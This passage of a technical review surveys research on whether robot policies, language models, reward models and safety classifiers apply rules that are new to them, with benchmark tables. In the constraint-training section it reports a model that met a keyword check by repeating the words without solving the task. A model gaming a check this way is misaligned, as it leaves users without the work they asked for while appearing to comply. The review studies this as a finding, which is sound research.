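GenZ-LTL, the method in *One Subgoal at a Time*, gives the policy single subgoals instead of the formula. A standard algorithm converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of stages and the events that lead from one to the next. For the current stage, the system lists the possible subgoals, each with something to reach and a set of things to avoid. The policy receives one of these, such as "reach the cup, avoid blue", and gets another when the stage changes. In training, it practices single subgoals drawn from the full set, so even a very long new formula gives it only familiar kinds of subgoals.

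GenZ-LTL can also hide the colors from the policy. Suppose separate sensors show that, in one direction, the nearest green zone is 5 meters away, the nearest blue zone 3 meters and the nearest yellow zone 2 meters. If the subgoal is to reach green and avoid blue and yellow, the policy receives two numbers for that direction, 5 for the target and 2 for the nearest danger. It can't memorize a separate response for each forbidden color, because its input doesn't identify which colors are forbidden. EMMA similarly replaced each figure in MESSENGER with information about its role. The simplification requires the same type of sensor for every color.

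The researchers compared five methods on 16 formulas. In one environment, the agent moves between letters on a grid, and in the other, a simulated robot drives among colored zones. The harder formulas have longer sequences and more things to avoid. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that satisfied the formula, followed by the percentage that violated it. The remaining runs did neither.

| Method | Input to the policy | Letters, simpler | Letters, harder | Zones, simpler | Zones, harder |
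|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | Remaining formula | 62 / 7 | 24 / 20 | 57 / 17 | 12 / 17 |
| RAD-embeddings | Whole automaton | 90 / 4 | 82 / 7 | 94 / 4 | 70 / 0 |
| DeepLTL | Sequence of subgoals | 87 / 0 | 76 / 1 | 91 / 4 | 87 / 3 |
| GCRL-LTL | Goals from a planned sequence | 87 / 3 | 65 / 11 | 88 / 5 | 70 / 9 |
| GenZ-LTL | Current subgoal only | 98 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 99 / 1 | 98 / 1 |

RAD-embeddings' success rate in the zones fell from 0.94 to 0.70, but its violation rate also fell, from 0.04 to almost zero. It failed by not finishing the task rather than by breaking the rules, which is usually better. LTL2Action failed in both ways. One of the harder formulas required the robot to avoid magenta and yellow until it reached blue, then avoid green until it reached yellow, then go to green, and finally avoid blue until it reached magenta. LTL2Action violated it in 49% of runs, RAD-embeddings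 in 2% and GenZ-LTL in 1%.

GCRL-LTL also breaks formulas into goals, but its success rate fell to 70% and its violations rose to 9% on the harder zone formulas, so decomposition alone is not enough. GenZ-LTL, unlike GCRL-LTL, treats everything on the "avoid" list as a hard constraint during training, because a single violation makes the formula impossible to satisfy. In a separate test, both this treatment and the simplified sensor input improved results, so decomposition explains only part of GenZ-LTL's performance.

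In the test closest to a standing norm, the robot had to keep visiting blue and green zones and never enter yellow or magenta ones, in runs ten times as long as those in training. GenZ-LTL broke the ban in 7% of runs, GCRL-LTL in 37% and DeepLTL in 39%. GenZ-LTL was clearly using the rule, but not reliably enough for an owner who wanted the robot to stay out altogether.

### What decomposition depends on

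Decomposition is probably the best remedy so far for rules with an unfamiliar structure, because it replaces the network's guess about a new formula with a calculation. The network still has to carry out each part, and inaccurate inputs can make the calculation wrong.

A household owner would give the robot a sentence, which a parser would have to turn into a formula. "Do not enter the blue room" should become a permanent ban, G ¬blue, where G means "always". If the parser instead produces ¬blue U charger, where U means "until", the robot may enter the room after charging and still satisfy its formula. The smaller GPT-3 model's errors on gSCAN were of this general kind. The experiments with GenZ-LTL started from correct formulas, so they don't measure this risk.

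The system also needs a detector that identifies which conditions in the formula are true at each step. GenZ-LTL assumes a correct one. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector together with the policy, using only images, formulas and rewards. The agent received 1 when it satisfied the formula, −1 when it made satisfaction impossible and 0 otherwise. If the formula is "avoid lava until you reach the door" and the agent gets −1 for stepping on a tile, that tile must be lava. Each formula provides only a few such clues, but training on many formulas provided enough for the detector to learn what the symbols meant.

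This agent performed almost as well on new formulas as one with a perfect detector. Pannacci and colleagues built it on LTL2Action, though they say the approach would work with other ways of encoding progress through a formula. The test formulas used the same symbols as the training formulas, for the same kinds of things. The agent would still fail to follow a rule about a brass handle if no training formula had a symbol for one.

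The network must also have learned each subgoal correctly. If the robot practiced "reach the cup, avoid blue" only in homes where the blue door was last, it may avoid the last door under every formula that contains that subgoal. GenZ-LTL's experiments make this unlikely because they place zones at random and draw subgoals from the full set. But drawing from the full set also means they did not test a new subgoal. Small errors also add up over a long rule. A robot that completes each subgoal correctly 99% of the time completes a rule with ten subgoals about 90% of the time, if errors are independent.

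Handling one subgoal at a time can also lead an agent into a dead end. Suppose a robot must fetch a cup and then stay out of the green corridor until it reaches the charger. The nearest cup is in a room that opens only onto that corridor. The robot is allowed to go in, but once it has the cup, it can't leave without breaking the rule. A robot that looked further ahead would choose a different cup. *One Subgoal at a Time* acknowledges that this greedy approach can miss solutions that exist, and Jackermeier and colleagues call such behavior myopic.

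*SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) compares the same five methods in harder settings, with 19 variants of the environments that include moving zones, camera images and robots with different bodies. In one variant, a formula can set different rules for a robot arm and its gripper, so the gripper may enter a zone that the rest of the arm must avoid. The benchmark supplies correct information about which conditions hold, so it doesn't test the detector. All four researchers also worked on GenZ-LTL, so independent groups still need to try the benchmark.

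*SpecMAGIC* (2026) extends the problem to new formulas for teams of agents that have to coordinate. Decomposition is harder there because some rules can't be split into a separate part for each agent. If two robots must never be in the corridor together, neither can tell from its own position whether it may go in.

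## Do robot policies follow the instruction or what usually accompanies it?

A *vision-language-action model* is a network that is trained on images and text, and then learns from recorded demonstrations to turn a camera view and a written instruction into robot arm movements. These models give the clearest causal evidence about what an input channel does, because researchers can change the instruction, move the objects or block connections inside the network while keeping everything else the same. Their instructions are tasks such as "put the soup in the basket", not norms, and they learn by imitation instead of reward. But they can still fit their training data by using cues that merely accompany the instruction, as the household robot did with the last door.

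Such a model can go wrong in two ways. In a *scene shortcut*, the arm carries out whatever task usually went with the scene in training, and the instruction has little effect. In an *instruction shortcut*, the instruction does affect what the arm does, but only by triggering a memorized movement. For example, if the soup always stood on the left of the table in training, the word "soup" sends the arm to the left, whatever is there now.

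### When the scene gives the task away

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy without showing it the instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions. The instructions helped so little because the policy could infer the task from the scene.

Lian and colleagues explain this with a limit on how much an instruction can tell a policy:

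I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene).

The left side is the information that the instruction and action share once the scene is known, and the right side is the uncertainty that remains about the instruction. If each scene appears with only one instruction, that uncertainty is zero, and the network can fit the demonstrations without using the text. If ten equally common tasks share a scene, the uncertainty is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

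In LIBERO, a widely used set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks in four groups, the scene generally identifies the task except in the "Goal" group, whose ten tasks share one scene. Success by a policy trained without instructions doesn't prove that a policy trained with them ignores them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore took three policies trained with instructions and removed the text at test time. With instructions, every policy in the table scored between 85% and 99% on every group.

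| Success without instructions (%) | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' policy, trained without them | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

Most of the Goal scores are close to 10%, the score a policy would get by always doing the same task. π0 and π0.5 come from Physical Intelligence. π0 depends on its instructions far more than OpenVLA-OFT does, but this dependence doesn't make it follow them correctly.

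Standard LIBERO scores don't show these differences because the test tasks are nearly identical to the training tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved objects and changed requests. Policies that had scored above 90% failed almost completely, although π0.5 still managed 38% on the Goal tasks with moved objects. In some trials, a policy made almost the same movement when the instruction was "xxx", or reached for a bottle that was no longer there. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the policies had memorized action sequences.

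Later work supports a more cautious reading. The way the benchmark's software delivers instructions may have contributed to the collapse. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) corrected this problem and found that π0.5 scored 9–47% with swapped objects and 11–53% with changed tasks, depending on the group. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up by several of the original researchers, acknowledges that such failures don't by themselves establish memorization. It also reports that OpenVLA-OFT scored 94.6% with reworded instructions, compared with 97.1% normally. A policy that hardly uses its instructions would also lose little when they are reworded, so this small drop doesn't establish that OpenVLA-OFT follows them.

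### Asking for something else in a familiar scene

Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new requests for familiar LIBERO scenes. Some requests named objects that had only appeared in the background during fine-tuning, and others named objects that had not appeared at all. For each request, the researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot completed the request. They recorded the same for the scene's usual task.

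| Policy | Touched requested object | Touched usual object | Completed request | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

All three policies performed the usual task far more often than the one requested. Lack of skill explains only part of this, because average success rose from 20% to 40% when the researchers removed the usual object from 15 of the tasks and kept the requests the same.

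The same thing happened on a physical arm. Fang and colleagues gave the π0.5 model 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one for each of the others. When then asked for the left cup, the model touched it in 20% of trials. When asked for the right cup, it touched it in 30%.

A robot that performs the usual task may still be using the instruction. In LIBERO's Object tasks, the requested object was always in one of two places during training. If the soup and the butter shared a place, an arm that has learned to link the word "butter" to that place will go there and may pick up the soup. This would count as following the scene under Fang and colleagues' measure.

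### Moved objects and changed requests

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two shortcuts by choosing scenes where each would lead the arm to a different place. They tested six models on five Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the arm was heading even if it then dropped the object.

In the first test, the requested object swapped places with another object and the instruction stayed the same. Five of the models closed the gripper at the object's old place in 796 of 800 trials and never on the object. π0.5 went to the old place in 121 of 200 trials and to the object in 42. This test can't identify the shortcut, because a model could have linked the old place to either the scene or the instruction.

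The researchers then kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object, using an instruction the model had been trained on in another scene. The requested object was not where it had been during training, so the arm could go to three distinct places.

| Model | Trials | Place of the scene's usual target | Training place of the requested object | The requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
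| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA relied on the scene shortcut, and the three π models relied on the instruction shortcut. The arm went to the requested object in two of 1,000 trials.

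### Blocking one route at a time

π0.5 might fail because it can't find the moved object, because it finds the object but doesn't use that information, or because something else overrides it. Zhang and colleagues began with the network's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each part of the input draws on every other part. In π0.5, the object's name drew on the image patches showing the moved object about six times as much as on an average patch. In π0 there was no such preference. So π0.5 apparently located the object, although its arm usually went elsewhere.

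They blocked connections to test whether this information affected the movement. π0.5 has two routes from the instruction to the part of the model that generates movements. On the *grounding route*, information from the instruction passes into the image patches and from there to the movement part. On the *direct route*, it passes straight from the instruction to the movement part. Setting the relevant attention weights to zero closes one route and leaves the other open.

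| Route blocked in π0.5 | Reached moved object | Went to its old place | Task completed | Reached object in familiar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 | 119 | 15 | 200 of 200 |
| Grounding | 0 of 200 | 112 | 5 | Not tested in this run |
| Direct | 64 of 200 | 61 | 81 | 199 of 200 |
| Both | 4 of 200 | 86 | 8 | Not tested in this run |

The count of reaches excludes trials from two of the five tasks, because the moved object stood where another object had been in training and the arm might have gone there out of habit. Completed tasks can therefore outnumber reaches. With those trials included, blocking the direct route raised the number of reaches from 43 to 104.

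Blocking the grounding route eliminated all 29 reaches, so π0.5 was using the information to locate the object. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the reaches, so the instruction was pulling the arm in two directions at once. A repeat with 250 trials per condition gave the same pattern. In familiar scenes, both routes lead to the same place, so the direct route looks harmless there and training creates little pressure to weaken it.

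Zhang and colleagues also fed the direct route an instruction for a different object while the image patches still received the original instruction. In 16 of 50 trials of a task with orange juice, the arm went to the place where the other object had been during training. It never went there when the direct route carried the original instruction or nothing. This is strong evidence that the direct route can use an instruction to look up a place.

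π0 behaves much like π0.5 from the outside, but the same operation didn't help it. With the direct route blocked, it still went to the old place in 198 of 200 trials. Its problem seems to be that it can't connect the name to the moved object in the first place.

The two routes are not fully separate, because the model has already mixed some image information into the instruction by the time the movement part uses it. The blocking experiments also cover only two models, in simulation. But the opposite effects in π0.5 are too large to dismiss.

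### What sensitivity to an instruction shows

Changing the request changed where π0 went in nearly every trial, but π0 never went to the requested object. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test that measured only whether behavior depends on the instruction, so a high score on such a test doesn't show that a network uses the instruction's meaning.

A policy that adjusts to what it sees may still not be following the instruction. Chen and colleagues labeled 381 trials in which they had altered π0.5's tasks. The policy followed a familiar behavior in 69%, followed or nearly followed the altered task in 27%, and moved incoherently in 4%. When they shifted a target by 10 centimeters, the arm usually adjusted. But in all nine trials where they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm tracked the wrong object, which was now near the requested object's usual place.

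A policy may encode the requested target internally without following the instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that researchers could recover the target from several policies' internal states, even though changing the instruction often failed to redirect the arm.

These results suggest testing the household robot with both kinds of counterfactual pair. If the robot takes the same route under "do not enter the blue room" and "do not enter the green room", it may be relying on the scene. If its route changes, it may be following the rules, or it may be retrieving a detour that worked for each rule in the training homes. The tester has to move the blue door to distinguish between these two explanations.

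### Remedies and their costs

One remedy amplifies the instruction's influence without retraining the policy. Fang and colleagues compute the movement with and without the instruction, and then exaggerate the difference:

movement = without + ω (with − without),

where ω is greater than 1. For π0.5, this raised the rate of touching the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%, and to 46.3% when they trained a separate policy to supply the movement without an instruction. Each decision took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long.

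This helps against a scene shortcut but can reinforce an instruction shortcut, because it amplifies both routes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with moved objects, it reduced π0.5's reaches for the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 of 50, and most of the other reaches went to the butter in the soup's old place. It also lowered success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%.

Their own method, *Pathway-Separated Guidance*, treats the routes separately. π0.5 starts each movement from random numbers and refines them in small steps. At each step, the method runs the network normally and with each route blocked, and replaces the proposed change v with

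v′ = v + 5g − d,

where g is what the grounding route contributes to v and d is what the direct route contributes. Suppose positive numbers mean right, the soup has moved to the right, and v = −1, g = 0.4 and d = −1.2. Then v′ = −1 + 2 + 1.2 = 2.2, and the arm turns right. If the two contributions simply add up, the change without any instruction is −1 − 0.4 + 1.2 = −0.2. Fang and colleagues' formula with ω = 1.5 would then give −0.2 + 1.5 × (−0.8) = −1.4, sending the arm further left.

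On LIBERO's Object tasks with moved objects, the method raised the share of trials in which π0.5 reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share in which it completed the task from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%, and each decision took roughly 50% longer. Some test episodes overlapped with those used to choose the weights 5 and 1. On the episodes that did not overlap, the gain was smaller, with success rising from 13.9% to 28.2%.

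The method can only strengthen an ability the policy already has. It did not increase reaches for the barbecue sauce, whose name didn't single out the right object in the image. On π0, it produced 6 reaches in 500 trials and no completed tasks.

*Task scrubbing* tackles the scene shortcut during training. A small extra network is trained to identify the task from the policy's visual features, while the visual part of the policy is trained to make that network fail. This makes the visual cue unreliable, so the task becomes easier to identify from the instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two tasks, each with its own camera angle, and then tested them with the angles swapped. The table shows average results before and after scrubbing.

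| Policy | Success with exchanged angles | Followed the angle instead | Success with familiar angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

One of the three π0.5 training runs still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time. The method also needs task labels, and Gerigk and colleagues tuned its strength for each model using trials with exchanged cues. A developer who doesn't know which cue to exchange can't tune it this way, and the researchers have not yet found a reliable way to tune it on familiar trials alone. They tested only pairs of tasks.

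Their results also show that a model's reliance on a shortcut can vary. π0 followed the visual cue in 99% of these trials, but never went to the scene's usual target in Zhang and colleagues' test with changed requests. The fine-tuning data must account for much of this difference. Exchanging camera angles doesn't move the target, so a policy with an instruction shortcut could pass this test.

Gerigk and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, penalizing attention to the image. Changes in the instruction then accounted for more than 90% of the measured influence on the network's internal representation of the action. Even so, π0 followed the camera angle in 68% of trials and π0.5 in 79%.

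Chen and colleagues instead changed the demonstrations, so that the same instruction called for different movements in visibly different scenes. A physical arm trained on 400 demonstrations in a single layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with the object in a new position. Spreading the 400 demonstrations over four layouts raised the number of successes to 30, and training on matched pairs of layouts raised it to 35. Success in familiar positions fell only from 40 to 37 of 40 trials.

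The varied scenes must show which movement is correct. In one simulated version, the researchers mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

This training also helped mainly with the features it varied. In simulation, average success rose from 36% to 59% with swapped objects, but only from 21% to 28% with changed requests. One group of training tasks varied where objects stood but always named a bowl, and the trained policy still picked up the bowl when the instruction named something else. A household robot could make the same mistake if it practiced avoiding a blue door in many positions but never had a rule about any other door. It might learn to find the blue door anywhere and still avoid it when the rule names the green one.

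## Do language models apply written rules that are new to them?

A language model is trained on far more rules than any robot policy, since its training text includes laws, game manuals and house rules, and developers then train it further to follow instructions. This training should help it apply a new rule, but it also means that testers can rarely be sure a rule is new. However, they can compare the model's performance on rules that developers are known to use in training with its performance on rules written later.

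### Old constraints and new ones

IFEval, a widely used benchmark, adds constraints to ordinary requests, such as a maximum number of sentences or a word that must appear three times. Its constraints come from 25 templates, and a short program can check each one. Like norms, they leave the task unchanged. Many leading models score above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, wrote 58 new constraints and attached them to 300 requests from real users. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and others involve counting words or copying part of the request. On this benchmark, IFBench, leading models of the time such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on *NormGym* suggest that newer models are much stronger, so the IFBench scores are more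 useful as evidence about training than as a measure of current ability.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the 25 old constraints. This is plausible, because developers often generate practice data for this kind of test, and the Nemotron-4 report describes building such data from IFEval's list. But Pyatkin and colleagues also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so a model that had practiced neither set might still score lower on the new one. The drop from 80% to 50% could therefore come from unfamiliarity, difficulty or both.

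A crossover experiment would help show whether a model fails a new constraint because the constraint is hard or because the model hasn't practiced it. The tester trains one copy of a model on half the constraints and a second copy on the other half, then tests both copies on all of them. If the copy that practiced a constraint satisfies it 50% of the time and the other copy 45%, the failures are mostly due to the constraint's difficulty. If the figures are 90% and 45%, the second copy's failures are mostly due to lack of practice.

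Pyatkin and colleagues tested whether familiarity matters for the numbers inside constraints. They trained copies of a model on the same templates with different numbers, then gave every copy the same test, so harder questions can't explain the differences in score. One copy trained on numbers from the test's range, one on a wider range, and one on numbers that never occurred in the test. For example, the third copy trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and was then tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lowest. The copy trained on the wider range did as well as the one trained on the test's own range, and often better. So familiarity matters, at least for numbers. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap between the two benchmarks familiarity explains, because a new number in an old template is a much smaller change than a new constraint.

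### What practice with other constraints adds

Constraints that a program can check are convenient for reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to each request, the program checks them, and training makes answers like those that passed more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models this way on IFEval's constraints and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 92.2% on IFEval and about 45% on IFBench, compared with 82.4% and 28.9% for the standard release of the same model, Tülu 3. The training clearly helped with constraints the model had not practiced, but failures fell by less than a quarter on IFBench, compared with more than half on IFEval.

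Variety helped here, as it had helped Hill and colleagues' agents. Training with up to five or six constraints per request worked better than training with up to three, even though no test request had more than three. The researchers also left out some categories of constraint. Omitting length limits or keywords hurt the IFEval score most, while omitting rules about capital letters or format hardly mattered. The model had little left to learn about format, since it already satisfied 94% of format constraints before this training, compared with only 69% of length constraints. The small effect of omitting format rules is therefore weak evidence of transfer from other categories.

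The choice of starting model had a less expected effect. For each of three model families, the researchers trained both a chatbot version and the *base* version, which had only learned to predict text. The base versions also learned to write out their reasoning before answering.

| Model family and starting version | Old constraints (%) | New constraints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, chatbot (Tülu 3) | 92.2 | 44.6 |
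| Llama 3.1, base with reasoning | 88.2 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5, chatbot | 89.1 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5, base with reasoning | 87.8 | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2, chatbot | 74.5 | 44.6 |
| OLMo 2, base with reasoning | 70.4 | 46.6 |

In every model family, the version that did better on the old constraints did worse on the new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the better scores on new constraints to the reasoning. That is a reasonable guess, but the two versions also differed in their earlier training.

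Some of the trained models satisfied the constraint without doing the task. Given a math problem about a flower shop's prices and a list of words to include, one model printed the words repeatedly and never solved the problem. The researchers tried adding a second reward for the general quality of the answer. Training only on constraints had lowered the model's score on a benchmark of general chat quality from 33.5 to 21.3, and with the second reward the score was 31.6. But the model trained with both rewards scored 30% on new constraints, compared with 44.6% without the second reward and 25.5% before any of this training, so most of the improvement on new constraints was lost in that run. This is discouraging for norms, because an agent has to follow them while also doing something else well.

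Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *VERIF*. They trained an early version of Tülu 3 on 22,000 requests with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Programs checked length, format and keywords, and a second language model judged constraints that no simple program can check, such as style. The model's score on IFEval rose from 68.4% to 84.5%, and the researchers report gains on types of constraint that were missing from the training data. All the training requests were single messages in English, but the model also got better at conversations in several languages. Its score on a test of *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, rose from 33.2% to 54.7%. This is good evidence of transfer, although the model may have practiced some of the types of constraint missing from this data in earlier training.

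### Judging an answer by a stated principle

The closest thing language models have to a conditioned value function is a *reward model* that takes a rule as input. Reward models score the answers of other models during training. Most of them learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, with no statement of why one was better, so each ends up with a single built-in standard. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, instead trained a model to compute a score

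S(P, Q, X),

where P is a principle in plain language, Q a question and X a candidate answer. The principle has the role of the norm in Q(s, a, n), the question that of the state, and the answer that of the action. The difference is that S rates a finished answer and doesn't estimate any future reward.

The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, such as favoring clear language without jargon, and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. For each principle and question, a range of language models wrote answers that tried to follow the principle, and four strong models ranked the answers. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train RewardAnything, built on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, to write out its reasoning and produce scores and a ranking close to the consensus of the four. Its reward fell more when it confused a very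 good answer with a poor one than when it confused two poor ones. Two people also checked each test ranking, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly under the 50 new principles (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| RewardAnything without written reasoning | 73.9 |
| Same design, trained and tested without principles | 67.4 |
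| Same data, trained by imitation | 62.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 |

An 8-billion-parameter model nearly matches GPT-4.1 on principles it was not trained on, so it has learned something general. The version trained by imitation did worse on new principles than the model it started from, and Yu and colleagues suspect that it memorized its training examples.

However, a model that never saw any principle still ranked 67.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The candidate answers came from models of very different strength trying to follow the same principle, and the stronger models presumably succeeded more often, so a judge could do fairly well by recognizing good writing in general. The 50 test principles also came from the same list, authors and five categories as the other 150, which makes this one of the milder tests of whether a model can apply a new rule.

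The problem is worse in a second benchmark, PrincipleBench, where a model can score almost as well without seeing the principles. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to judge whether an answer satisfies a given principle, and scored each answer by how strongly the model favored "yes" over "no". They then built PrincipleBench from 487 pairs of answers in which three people agreed that one answer satisfied a principle and the other didn't. Their model chose correctly in 91.6% of pairs. An ordinary reward model, trained on the same questions and answers but given no principle, chose correctly in 89.5%.

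So stating the principle added about two percentage points. The benchmark's seven principles cover qualities such as clarity, accuracy and avoiding needless repetition, and an answer that fails on one of these is usually the worse answer anyway. The principles are also hardly new to the scorer, since clarity, accuracy and relevance were the most common themes in its training data. RewardAnything scored only 73.5% on PrincipleBench, but that figure isn't comparable with the other two. RewardAnything compares answers side by side and had to pick the right one in both orders, which random guessing would do a quarter of the time.

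Both benchmarks lack counterfactual pairs, such as the same two answers judged once under a principle favoring brevity and once under a principle favoring detail.

### One image, five policies

Safety classifiers, which decide whether to block a text or an image, come closer to this design because what counts as a violation depends on who is asking. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied five written policies to the same images. The most permissive, L1, allows everything, and the strictest, L5, prohibits even a kiss. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, on one policy each and tested each copy on all five.

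The L1 figures are accuracy. The others are *F1 scores*, which combine the share of violations a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A classifier that makes no mistakes scores 100.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| Imitation on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement on L1 | 50 | 21 | 35 | 71 | 66 |
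| Imitation on L5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |
| Reinforcement on L5 | 42 | 18 | 38 | 72 | 73 |

The second row shows pattern-matching at its simplest. The correct answer for every training image was "safe", so the model learned to answer "safe" and stopped using the policy altogether. Reinforcement learning caused less overfitting, as Piao and colleagues point out, but it also taught the model very little. After reinforcement learning on a policy that allows everything, the model still called half the images unsafe.

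A model trained on only one policy can ignore its norm channel during training, so this is a harsh test. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, a 2024 study of chatbots that take a written safety policy, Zhang and colleagues instead paired each training request with four policies, chosen so that some allowed what the request asked for and others didn't. They also kept three subjects (weapons, drugs and sexual content) out of training and tested the model on policies about them. An answer's score was its helpfulness, from 0 to 1, made negative if the answer broke the policy. A refusal scored 0.

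| Llama 3.1 8B | Familiar policies | New policies |
|---|---|---|
| Given the policy, no special training | 0.182 | 0.091 |
| After training on many policies | 0.408 | 0.293 |
| Gain from training | 0.226 | 0.202 |

The trained model's score falls from 0.408 to 0.293 on the new policies, but the untrained model's score falls by nearly as much. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the new policies being harder, not from overfitting, and the benefit of training carried over almost completely. The headline scores on IFBench lack this kind of comparison with an untrained model.

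However, training raised the share of answers that were helpful but broke the policy, from 2.0% to 5.2% under familiar policies and from 2.9% to 8.0% under new ones. The combined score obscures this increase because it rises when a model refuses less and helps more, as the trained model did. Someone who cares mainly about violations might prefer the untrained model.

Writing out reasoning seems to help classifiers more with new policies than with familiar ones. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter classifier on one fixed list of harms. On standard safety tests, the version that reasoned first had an F1 of 0.841 out of 1, and the other had 0.832. The gap was wider on custom policies, where the version with reasoning scored 0.878 and the other 0.845. Some of those policies contradict the training list, such as by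 allowing slurs in a game's dialogue. On the human-written test policies from Zhang and colleagues' study, the version without reasoning (0.818) did no better than the model before any training (0.822), while the version with reasoning reached 0.882. Training on just 500 examples with reasoning gave an average F1 of 0.864 on custom policies.

Adding policies to the training data doesn't always help a model with policies it wasn't trained on. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier with 600 million parameters on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a conversation or a record of an agent's actions. They then added data based on the training policies of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for judging whether an agent's actions broke a given policy.

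| Benchmark | F1 without added policies | F1 with added policies |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | 64.78 | 70.26 |
| DynaBench | 74.93 | 75.32 |
| ATBench | 66.40 | 66.54 |

The classifier improved on the benchmark whose policies resembled the new training data and barely improved on the others. Among the others, DynaBench is the informative one because it also supplies a policy with each case, so a classifier that had learned to apply policies in general should have improved there too. ATBench, which tests for unsafe actions by agents, supplies no such policy. For comparison with the starting score of 64.78, a classifier that flags every case gets an F1 of 66.7 if half the cases are violations.

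It is unclear why Zhang and colleagues' training transferred and this training didn't. Their model was more than ten times larger, and they deliberately paired the same request with policies that had conflicting rules for it. Either difference could explain this, and nobody seems to have varied them one at a time.

### When the shape of a sentence gives the answer

A model can learn to recognize rules by their wording rather than their meaning. If every prohibition in training begins with "do not", a model may treat "entry is for staff only" as information rather than a prohibition. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested for something similar using facts instead of rules. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on statements linking pairs of names, such as a city and its country, and gave each kind of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. They then tested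 the models on the facts in their usual sentence pattern and in patterns from other subject areas.

| Change to the wording (13-billion-parameter model) | Usual pattern | Borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Each score is the share of answers that named the expected partner. Swapping the pattern cut accuracy by more than half, but replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the usual pattern made almost no difference. Results were much the same for the 1-billion-parameter model, so size did not prevent the problem.

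The experiment may overstate the problem, because models sometimes had to rely on the sentence pattern to tell what a question was about. The researchers wrote every sentence to say only that two things were related, so as not to reveal the subject. A writer is related to a birthplace, an occupation and a native language, so without the pattern a model could not always tell which one was meant.

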